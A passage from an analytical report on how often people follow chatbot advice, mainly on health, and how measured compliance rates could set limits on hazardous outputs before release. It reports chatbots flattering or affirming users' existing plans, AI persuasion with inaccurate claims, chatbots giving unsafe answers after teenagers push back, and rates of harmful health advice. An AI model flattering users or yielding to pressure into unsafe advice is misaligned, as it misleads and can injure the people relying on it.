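Participants who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had. This gives mild support to the many experiments that measure only stated intentions, but participants gave both answers themselves and may have wanted them to be consistent.

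### Topic, severity and stakes

People who discussed health followed advice more often than those who discussed careers, and the other differences between topics could be due to chance. The rates for all three topics are below the 75.6% for the advice groups as a whole, and Luettgau and colleagues do not explain why. The topic analysis may have counted participants differently, so its figures are more useful for comparing topics than as compliance rates.

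The researchers measured severity by combining participants' own ratings with an AI model's reading of the conversations. People followed advice most often when their problem was moderately serious. Even among those with very severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, though this is hardly more than in the hobby group. Some advice about severe problems may take longer than three weeks to carry out.

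The researchers also used an AI model to rate the stakes of the most important advice in each conversation, based on how consequential, reversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people reported following advice when the stakes were high or very high, and the researchers found no clear link between stakes and compliance. They conclude that users do not rely on AI less when the stakes are higher.

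The trial is decent evidence that high stakes don't stop most people from reporting that they followed advice, but it can't show that stakes make no difference. The stakes score covers one piece of advice, but participants could say yes after following a different one. If the chatbot advised someone to change careers and update their CV, for example, they might have only updated their CV. The estimate also leaned slightly towards lower compliance at higher stakes, so people may have been a little more careful when the stakes were high.

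### Personalisation

The trial suggests that people follow advice slightly more readily when it seems made for them, a question the lawsuits over ChatGPT left open. Giving GPT-4o personal information about participants raised reported compliance by about 4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of just above zero to 8. The researchers assigned this at random, so the information probably caused the difference. Instructing the model to stress safety or give concrete steps had no clear effect.

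However, even the chatbot without personal information gave personal advice, because every version received the participant's answer to a question about their problem and then talked with them for 20 minutes. The extra information was demographic details and questionnaire results. The trial therefore compared personal advice with slightly more personal advice, and the gap between personal advice and a generic leaflet could be much larger.

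Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the effect could also be larger for consumer chatbots that remember hundreds of conversations. This is plausible, and it would matter for people like Bowen Wan and Scott Winters, but a trial in which each person had one conversation can't confirm it. They also found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. The trial did not randomize these behaviors, however, and people who invite flattery may differ in other ways. Younger people, religious believers and more experienced chatbot users were also more likely to report following the advice.

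### The replies that participants never saw

A filter removed harmful replies, so the 75.6% rate applies to mostly sound advice given after a general disclaimer, not to hazardous instructions.

The researchers reviewed the GPT-4o replies flagged by the screening and judged that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, these would have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants, or 0.96%. The share of participants is higher than the share of replies because each conversation contained many replies. Telling GPT-4o to stress safety did not measurably reduce the number of harmful replies.

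The true rate may have been higher, because the researchers reviewed only what the filter flagged. The filter was 96% accurate in a test, but the test left out examples with the middle level of harm and examples on which the experts disagreed. The experts often disagreed, especially about mental health, so there may be no single correct count.

The 0.09% rate also comes from a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and a general sample with mostly everyday problems. It does not describe current systems, and even for GPT-4o the rate could have been quite different among people with severe epilepsy or people asking about drugs.

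### Advising and persuading

Researchers can observe a donation directly, without relying on anyone's memory. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion.

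Participants who talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the evidence that advice had no effect is only weak to moderate. The figures are compatible with AI advice doing anything from lowering donations by about £10 to raising them by about £1.

Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet it did not clearly change how much they gave. One reason may be that it affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so it seems to have adjusted its advice to the person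 it was talking to.

Unchanged donations therefore don't show that people ignored the advice, since much of it may have endorsed what they already planned.

AI had a much larger effect when it was given a goal. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate to Save the Children by telling them what donations achieve. Other participants messaged professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Afterwards, everyone could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

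People gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a fundraiser, than after an unrelated conversation. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected no effect of either conversation. Even if persuasion fades, a person who acts on it immediately can do permanent damage.

An adviser is supposed to recommend what suits the person, while a persuader starts with an answer and looks for arguments that will get the person to accept it. A persuader pushes everyone the same way, so the average decision moves. An adviser might tell a generous person to keep more and a stingy one to give more, which could change many decisions without changing the average. Such offsetting changes were probably uncommon among Maier and colleagues' participants, whose initial plans closely predicted their final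 decisions.

The two experiments also differed in their charities, models, payments and conversation lengths, so the AI's goal may not explain the whole contrast. One offered a chance of winning £97 and had people talk with the AI for about four minutes, while the other offered a £1 bonus and conversations of about ten minutes.

A chatbot that gives a hazardous instruction by mistake is usually trying to advise. The donation experiment suggests that it may be most dangerous when the user already has a bad plan, because it will tend to approve the plan. But a chatbot that argues for its mistaken answer is persuading, whatever its developer intended, and people seem to have little defence against this. Hackenburg and colleagues found in experiments on political opinions that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether participants thought their partner had made things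 up had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

The number of claims the AI made mattered more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than champion debaters who had practised against it. Shorter replies might therefore make both a chatbot's mistakes and its good advice less convincing.

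### Patients who asked a chatbot before seeing a doctor

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used medical records to see what happened after patients consulted a chatbot. Their experiment, at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, covered 11,666 outpatient visits in June and early July 2025. When patients booked online, the researchers sent a link to a medical chatbot for a randomly chosen half of the appointments. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of those visits.

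The researchers conclude that access to the chatbot made patients less compliant with their physicians. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of respondents with access said they intended to follow the physician's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without. But only 13% of patients answered, and those with access were less likely to respond, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In the hospital's records, patients with access bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests about as often as other patients. Physicians whose patients had access rated them as less compliant, but only 171 physicians answered that survey, and the estimate is imprecise. The experiment therefore shows a fall in stated intention but no detectable change in what patients did.

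The chatbot affected what physicians prescribed. It attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Visits by patients with access to the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to end in a prescription, from an average of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to include a test, from an average of 23%. For patients who used the chatbot, Chen and colleagues estimate that prescriptions fell by about 27 points and tests rose by about 16.

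These changes occurred mostly among physicians who said they were open to patients' own medical knowledge. Patients probably repeated what the chatbot had told them, or asked for tests, and some physicians agreed. AI advice can therefore change a patient's treatment even if the patient does exactly what the physician says.

It is unclear whether this was good for patients. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics, and patients with access were no more likely to return within two weeks. But some may have missed a medicine they needed. A physician would probably catch an obviously dangerous suggestion, but a plausible bias towards or against a treatment could affect many patients.

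### Surveys of people who used AI for health advice

KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who asked about physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other health care provider about it. Of those who asked about mental health, 42% saw a professional.

Many of the others may have ignored the chatbot's safest advice, since nearly all the chatbot answers that Reis collected recommended seeing a professional. But some people in the survey only wanted general information or help with a test result, and a chatbot may not have told them to see anyone. Others may have been unable to follow the advice. About one in five users said a major reason for asking AI was that they could not afford to see a provider, and nearly as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

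*Millions of Americans Are Talking to AI* (Tangermann) reports a West Health-Gallup poll that asked more directly about missed care. Of those who had asked AI for health advice, 14% said they had skipped a medical visit they would otherwise have made. Some of these visits were surely unnecessary, and the poll doesn't show how many people should have gone. One in ten users said AI had given them potentially unsafe advice. This figure leaves out unsafe advice that users didn't recognize as unsafe, which they would be most likely to follow.

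### The Canadian finding on adverse effects

CP24's *Are Canadians turning to AI for medical advice?* (2026) describes a poll in which 46% of Canadians had asked AI for health advice in the past year. In November 2025, the polling firm Abacus Data conducted a separate survey of about 5,000 Canadians for the Canadian Medical Association. According to CTV News, people in that survey who followed AI's health advice were five times more likely to say it had caused an adverse reaction or negative effect on their health.

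Other versions of the finding go further. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Using AI for self-care often leads to harm* (2026) states as fact that these people were five times more likely to experience harms, though the harms were self-reported. In CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene survey finds* (2026), the association's president gives apparently the same figure for people who follow advice from any online source, and calls the outcome "self-harm", which normally means injuring oneself on purpose.

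The news reports don't give the exact question or the two percentages behind the ratio. A fivefold difference could mean 5% versus 1% or 50% versus 10%. The best clue to the wording comes from The Laker, a local news outlet. It reports that in one of the association's polls, 23% of people had experienced an "adverse reaction or negative health impact from following health advice found online". This suggests that the question covered all online advice, as it would have to, because people who never followed AI's advice can't have had a bad reaction to it.

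People who follow AI's advice could report more bad reactions simply because they try more online remedies of every kind. As an invented example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 people often try such remedies, and that 40% of them have had a bad reaction and 90% follow AI's advice. Of the 700 who rarely try them, 5% have had a bad reaction and 10% follow AI's advice. Even if that advice is no riskier than any other, about 33% of those who follow it would report a bad reaction, compared with 7% of everyone else.

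Illness could have a similar effect, because people with serious or long-lasting conditions have more reason to ask AI for help, and more can go wrong when they try a treatment. Some may also have turned to AI because an earlier remedy had made them ill. Following AI's advice may still have caused some of the reported harm, and the lawsuits show how that could happen, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

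Random assignment can show whether advice caused harm, at least for the kinds of harm that a trial measures. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6% to 8% of participants had markedly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up. The rates were very similar in the advice groups and the hobby group, so the personal advice probably did not cause the decline. Harmful replies had been filtered out of that advice. A survey of only the people who had followed the advice would have found many of the same cases, and its readers could easily have blamed the chatbot.

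## From compliance rates to deployment thresholds

Depending on the experiment, people follow anything from about a third to four fifths of the wrong advice they receive. To decide whether to release a chatbot, a developer has to combine that rate with how often the chatbot gives hazardous instructions and how much damage they do. The expected harm is

H = N × h × c × p × s

Here N is the number of conversations, h is the share of them with at least one hazardous instruction, c is the compliance rate, p is the chance that acting on such an instruction causes an injury, and s is the average severity of those injuries, for example in days in hospital.

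Companies know N, and researchers estimate h by having experts or AI models grade conversations. They estimate c from experiments. Nobody has measured p for chatbot advice, because that would require tracking people who had acted on hazardous instructions and counting the injuries. Lawsuits show that s can be as severe as death, but they can't be used to estimate the average because people rarely sue over minor harm.

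To estimate only the harm that the chatbot causes, subtract from c the share of people who would have done the same thing anyway.

### A worked example

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 22 of 2,302 conversations with GPT-4o would have contained a potentially harmful reply without the filter. At that rate, about 9,600 in a million conversations would contain one.

| Compliance rate | Who followed wrong advice at about this rate | People who would act, per million conversations |
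|---|---|---|
| 33% | Physicians who had first reached the right answer alone | 3,200 |
| 42% | People who heard harmful medical advice from a simulated voice assistant | 4,000 |
| 80% | People who chose to consult a chatbot about a puzzle | 7,600 |

These figures are rough because the inputs come from different studies. Nobody saw GPT-4o's harmful replies, so we don't know how many people would have followed them. The 42% reflects what people said they would do, the 80% comes from puzzles, and the model dates from May 2024. The count of 22 is also so small that, from chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.6% and 1.4%.

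The chance of injury is much more uncertain than the compliance rate. At 42% compliance, 4,000 people act on a harmful reply. If one in 100 of them is injured, there are 40 injuries, but at one in 10,000 the expected number is less than one. The highest compliance rate in the table is only 2.4 times the lowest, so even measuring compliance perfectly would leave most of the uncertainty.

### Working back to a limit

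Suppose a developer accepts one case per million conversations in which a person acts on a hazardous instruction. If people follow 42% of such instructions, at most 2.4 conversations per million can contain one (1 ÷ 0.42). GPT-4o's rate of potentially harmful replies was about 4,000 times that limit.

Warnings barely change this limit. A warning that cut compliance by a third, which is near the optimistic end of the estimates for specific warnings, would raise it from 2.4 to 3.6. A disclaimer would probably raise it to no more than about 2.6. A warning that stops a fraction r of the people who would otherwise comply multiplies the limit by 1 ÷ (1 − r). To make up for a rate 4,000 times too high, a warning would have to stop 99.975% of those people.

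A limit this low is also hard to check. If testers find no hazardous instructions in n representative conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 2.4 per million therefore takes about 1.25 million conversations with no failures. Experts can't read that many, and an AI judge that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000 would leave them about 1,250 false alarms to review. Testers can save work by concentrating on risky subjects such as drug doses, but they then need to know how often real users bring up those subjects.

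A limit of one act per million conversations can still allow many acts, because popular chatbots have so many users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, cite a figure of more than 700 million people using ChatGPT each week. If each had one conversation a week, the limit would allow 700 such acts every week.

### Rates for newer systems

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella provide the best evidence from real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories up to February 2026, which included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the replies for safety from 1 to 7, and each conversation received the score of its worst reply. About 22% of the health conversations scored 3 or below, which the researchers call high-risk.

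Many of those conversations contained no hazardous instruction. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 61. In 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the problem was. Some conversations were in both groups. If the 128 are typical of high-risk conversations, about 10% of all the health conversations contained incorrect or harmful advice. But no clinician checked the scores, and the "incorrect or harmful" category also includes sound advice that lacked a safety warning.

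The researchers found no sign that new versions of ChatGPT were safer. The high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, but the researchers had only 30 to 282 conversations per country with that model. The typical reply did not necessarily get worse. Newer models may hold longer conversations, which have more chances to include a bad reply, but users receive that reply either way.

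*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on cases based on questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists. The latest version covers 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, tested in May and June 2026. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. An error counted as severe only if three physicians unanimously agreed.

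More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending an urgent test. Even the worst system therefore probably made a severe error by recommending something harmful in fewer than 5% of cases (20% of 24.6% is 4.9%). The rate for ordinary questions may be lower, because these cases were puzzling enough for a physician to want help. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of real events.

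| What the raters counted | Share of conversations or cases | Per million | People who would act at 42% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful replies from GPT-4o (Luettgau and colleagues) | 0.96% | 9,600 | 4,000 |
| Severely harmful recommendations (Wu and colleagues) | probably under 5% | under 50,000 | under 21,000 |
| Incorrect or harmful health advice from ChatGPT (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | about 10% | about 100,000 | about 42,000 |

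The newer studies give higher figures than the GPT-4o trial, mostly because they covered only medical questions and used different standards. The results suggest that between 1% and 10% of health conversations contain potentially harmful advice. Advice that would *probably* injure the user must be much rarer. If 700 million people had one conversation a week and 7.7% of those were about health, as in the donated histories, there would be 54 million health conversations a week. At a 10% rate and 42% compliance, more than two million people would act on harmful advice every week. If one in ten of them were seriously injured, hospitals would surely have noticed 200,000 extra cases a week. So either most of this advice does little damage or the judge was too harsh.

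Other published rates are harder to use. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from five well-known chatbots were "highly problematic". In the 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots in *SAFE-Teen* (2026), the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety criteria, or 24.9% when their instructions took account of teenage users. But a chatbot can fail a criterion without telling anyone to do something dangerous.

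Some results are more encouraging. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the bromide patient's question to four chatbots in October 2026. None repeated the mistake, but their omissions were still a problem. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients talked to Google's medical chatbot AMIE while a physician watched, and the physicians seldom had to step in. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. Even 100 conversations without an intervention would be compatible with a true intervention rate of up to 3%.

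### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated, and here they probably aren't. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 hazardous instructions, of which 50 are plainly wrong and 50 subtly wrong. People follow plain errors about half as often as subtle ones, so assume rates of 40% and 80%. Then 20 people act on a plain error and 40 on a subtle one. If the developer removes all the plain errors, which are the easiest to find, the hazardous-output rate halves but the number of people who act falls only from 60 to 40.

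The user's behaviour can affect both the chatbot's output and the compliance rate. In *SAFE-Teen*, the rate at which chatbots failed to keep within safe limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when a teenager pushed back on an answer. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots when they lacked the teen-aware instructions. Someone who argues until the chatbot agrees presumably wants to act on the answer, so the people most likely to obtain a hazardous instruction may also be the most likely to follow it.

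#### More reliable systems

Compliance may rise as systems improve, because people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Wu and colleagues make this argument about physicians. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who got feedback let a reliable AI persuade them far more often than an unreliable one. If a developer halves the rate of hazardous outputs while compliance climbs from 42% to 60%, the number of people who act on those outputs falls by 29% instead of 50%.

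Compliance can't exceed 100%, though, so from 42% it can grow at most 2.4-fold. If the hazardous-output rate falls by a larger factor, a smaller share of conversations will lead to someone acting on hazardous instructions, however trusting people become. The total could still rise if people hold many more conversations or start asking about more serious matters.

#### Heavy and vulnerable users

A per-conversation rate doesn't show how much risk heavy users face. At the per-reply rate Luettgau and colleagues found for GPT-4o, someone who sent as many messages as Bowen Wan did would receive more than one potentially harmful reply every week.

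The donated histories show the same concentration. The 754 people who discussed health averaged about 21 such conversations each. If everyone had had 21 and the risk had been spread evenly, nearly all would have had at least one high-risk conversation. In fact, between 52% and 62% did, depending on the country, so a smaller group must have had a large share of the high-risk conversations.

Whether advice is hazardous can also depend on who receives it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rescored 5,657 conversations after showing the judge what each user had told ChatGPT earlier, such as that they had an ulcer. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe became high-risk, and the largest increase was in fitness advice. Heavy lifting, for example, suits many people but is bad advice after certain operations. A developer that tests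 replies without this history will underestimate h. It should probably also assume a high c for these hazards, because nothing in the reply would warn the user.

#### One fault, many people

Two systems with the same average error rate can be dangerous in different ways. One might make unrelated mistakes, while the other gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about a particular pair of drugs. Google Maps allegedly had the second kind of fault in Hickory, repeatedly directing drivers over a collapsed bridge.

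Random testing can miss a fault like this. If one conversation in 500,000 concerned that pair of drugs, a random test of 1.25 million conversations would include an average of 2.5 such conversations and have about an 8% chance of including none. If the question then became common, perhaps because of a news story, thousands of people might get the wrong answer within days. But a developer that hears about the fault can correct it for everyone at once.

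A limit that applies only before release is therefore not enough. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that drug companies must monitor medicines after approval, and that nothing comparable exists for chatbots' health advice. They suggest monitoring this advice by collecting donated conversations, which wouldn't require the developers' cooperation.

### How existing rules treat the user's decision

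Makers of medical devices already face a similar problem. Their main international standard, ISO 14971 (*Medical devices*, 2019), requires them to define objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Its method covers software sold as a medical device, and companies can apply it to other products.

The accompanying guidance, reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) as *IS/ISO/TR 24971* (2020), splits the probability of harm into P1, the chance that someone is exposed to a hazard, and P2, the chance that the exposure leads to harm. In one example, a wire inside a device loses its insulation, and the calculation includes a 10% chance that the user removes the cover and a 10% chance that they then touch the wire. Manufacturers can therefore take human behaviour into account when they have a sound estimate of it. When they can estimate only one of the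 two probabilities, the guidance allows them to set the other to 1, which for a chatbot could mean assuming that everyone complies.

According to the guidance, it is doubtful that anyone can estimate the probability of a software failure accurately. Without an estimate, the manufacturer has to evaluate the risk by its severity alone and concentrate on prevention. This is a reasonable objection to using the harm equation for rare, deadly mistakes, though the equation is more useful for common mistakes that testers can count.

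On an example scale in the guidance, harm is "frequent" at one in 1,000 or more and "improbable" below one in a million. In the worked example, 4,000 people per million act on a potentially harmful reply. If one in 100 of them is injured, the risk is 40 per million, which is "occasional" on that scale. Whether that is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is, such as a rash or death. The guidance advises manufacturers to choose their criteria before assessing the risk, so that the results don't influence the choice.

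Warnings come last in the order of preference, after safer design and protective measures. The guidance describes a single-use device that some users were likely to reuse even though they understood the warning against it. The manufacturer has to include that behaviour in its risk analysis and may need a remedy other than a warning. By the same reasoning, the developer of a medical chatbot couldn't dismiss the risk by telling people not to rely on it.

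#### Europe

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Article 9 requires suppliers to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 14 covers automation bias. Neither article sets a maximum rate of harm or a compliance rate for suppliers to assume. A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so these duties may not apply to the products in the ChatGPT lawsuits.

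Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, don't apply to anyone yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law now in force has moved the start date for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. When the changes were still a proposal, Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* noted that they concerned the timing of the articles and did not change their content.

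#### The United States

American rules can be looser for software that advises clinicians than for software that advises patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the US medical regulator issued on 29 January, explains when software for clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the FDA believes that automation bias increases when people lack time to consider other information. Software that gives such recommendations to patients counts as a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

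The evidence supports only part of this. Patients do have less knowledge to check advice against. But being able to review the basis for a recommendation is a weak safeguard, since citations seem to have misled the physicians in the skin study. The evidence on urgency is mixed, because countdowns barely changed how often people followed wrong advice.

Lawyers have read the FDA's new guidance as less strict. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes an earlier January version as more hands-off, and JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* notes that the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure from its discussion of one condition. The final text still includes both under another condition.

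#### Developers' own criteria

The release frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by 2025 mostly covered catastrophic dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. None set a maximum rate for everyday hazardous advice. Developers test for such advice, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped a release.

### Whether to assume that everyone complies

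Some would set c to 100% when calculating a limit. They argue mainly that compliance varies too much between people and situations for an average to protect those most at risk. A limit based on 42% would be too lax for someone like Sam Nelson, who believed that the chatbot "had to be right". Using a measured rate would also give developers an incentive to pick the study with the lowest one. And if developers could count on users to reject bad advice, they would have less reason to fix it.

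The opposing argument is that users do judge the advice they get, and that ignoring this distorts priorities. If an evaluation assumed that everyone obeys, a chatbot that tells people to eat gravel would get the same score as one that suggests a plausible but excessive dose. Developers would also get no credit for features that help people catch mistakes, such as links to sources that contradict a wrong answer.

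Raising the assumed compliance rate from 42% to 100% lowers the limit from 2.4 hazardous conversations per million to 1. That change is small compared with the other uncertainties, since published estimates of harmful output differ by a factor of ten and nobody knows the chance of injury to within a factor of 100. Because assuming full compliance tightens the limit relatively little, it is a reasonable precaution for mistakes that could kill or permanently injure someone. Measured compliance rates are more useful for deciding which mistakes to fix first, because they show where users are least able to protect themselves.

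### Counting the good advice

The choice matters more when a developer weighs harm against benefit. Let g be the share of conversations with useful advice that the user would otherwise have lacked, a the rate at which people follow such advice, and b the average benefit. The chatbot does more good than harm if

g × a × b > h × c × p × s

Suppose the expected harm from following a hazardous instruction is 100 times the benefit from following useful advice. In Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting experiment, people who got no warning followed about 86% of right advice and 46% of wrong advice. At those rates, a chatbot needs at least 54 useful conversations for every hazardous one for its benefits to outweigh its harms. If everyone followed hazardous instructions but only 86% followed useful advice, it would need about 116.

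GPT-4o had about one potentially harmful conversation in 105. It could pass the first test if just over half of its conversations were useful in this sense, but it could never pass the second. Assuming full compliance for harmful advice but not for useful advice can therefore determine whether a model passes. A fair comparison needs realistic compliance rates for both, particularly because people leave so much good advice unused. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 physicians wrote better treatment plans when they had access to AI, but they often left out valuable recommendations it had given them.

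The hardest quantity to estimate is g, because it depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, a higher share than following any of the AI systems. They argue that critics of medical AI should always ask "compared with what?" But a physician had already decided that these patients needed a specialist's opinion, so doing nothing was an unusually bad option. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who had no chatbot but could search the web chose the right response about as often as people with a chatbot.

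The answer also differs between users. An imperfect chatbot may be far better than nothing for someone who can't afford a doctor, but that person also has nobody to correct a dangerous reply, so a higher p may offset part of the higher b. Someone who skips an appointment because a chatbot reassured them gets worse advice than the doctor would have given. An average over both users could show a net benefit even though the second is worse off.

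Even a clear net benefit wouldn't justify every hazardous instruction. Under the ISO guidance, manufacturers may weigh an unacceptable risk against the benefits only if they can't practicably reduce it further, and they may not count business advantages as benefits. If a developer could prevent a dangerous reply by having the chatbot ask whether the user takes blood thinners, it would have to add that question, even if the chatbot had helped many other people.
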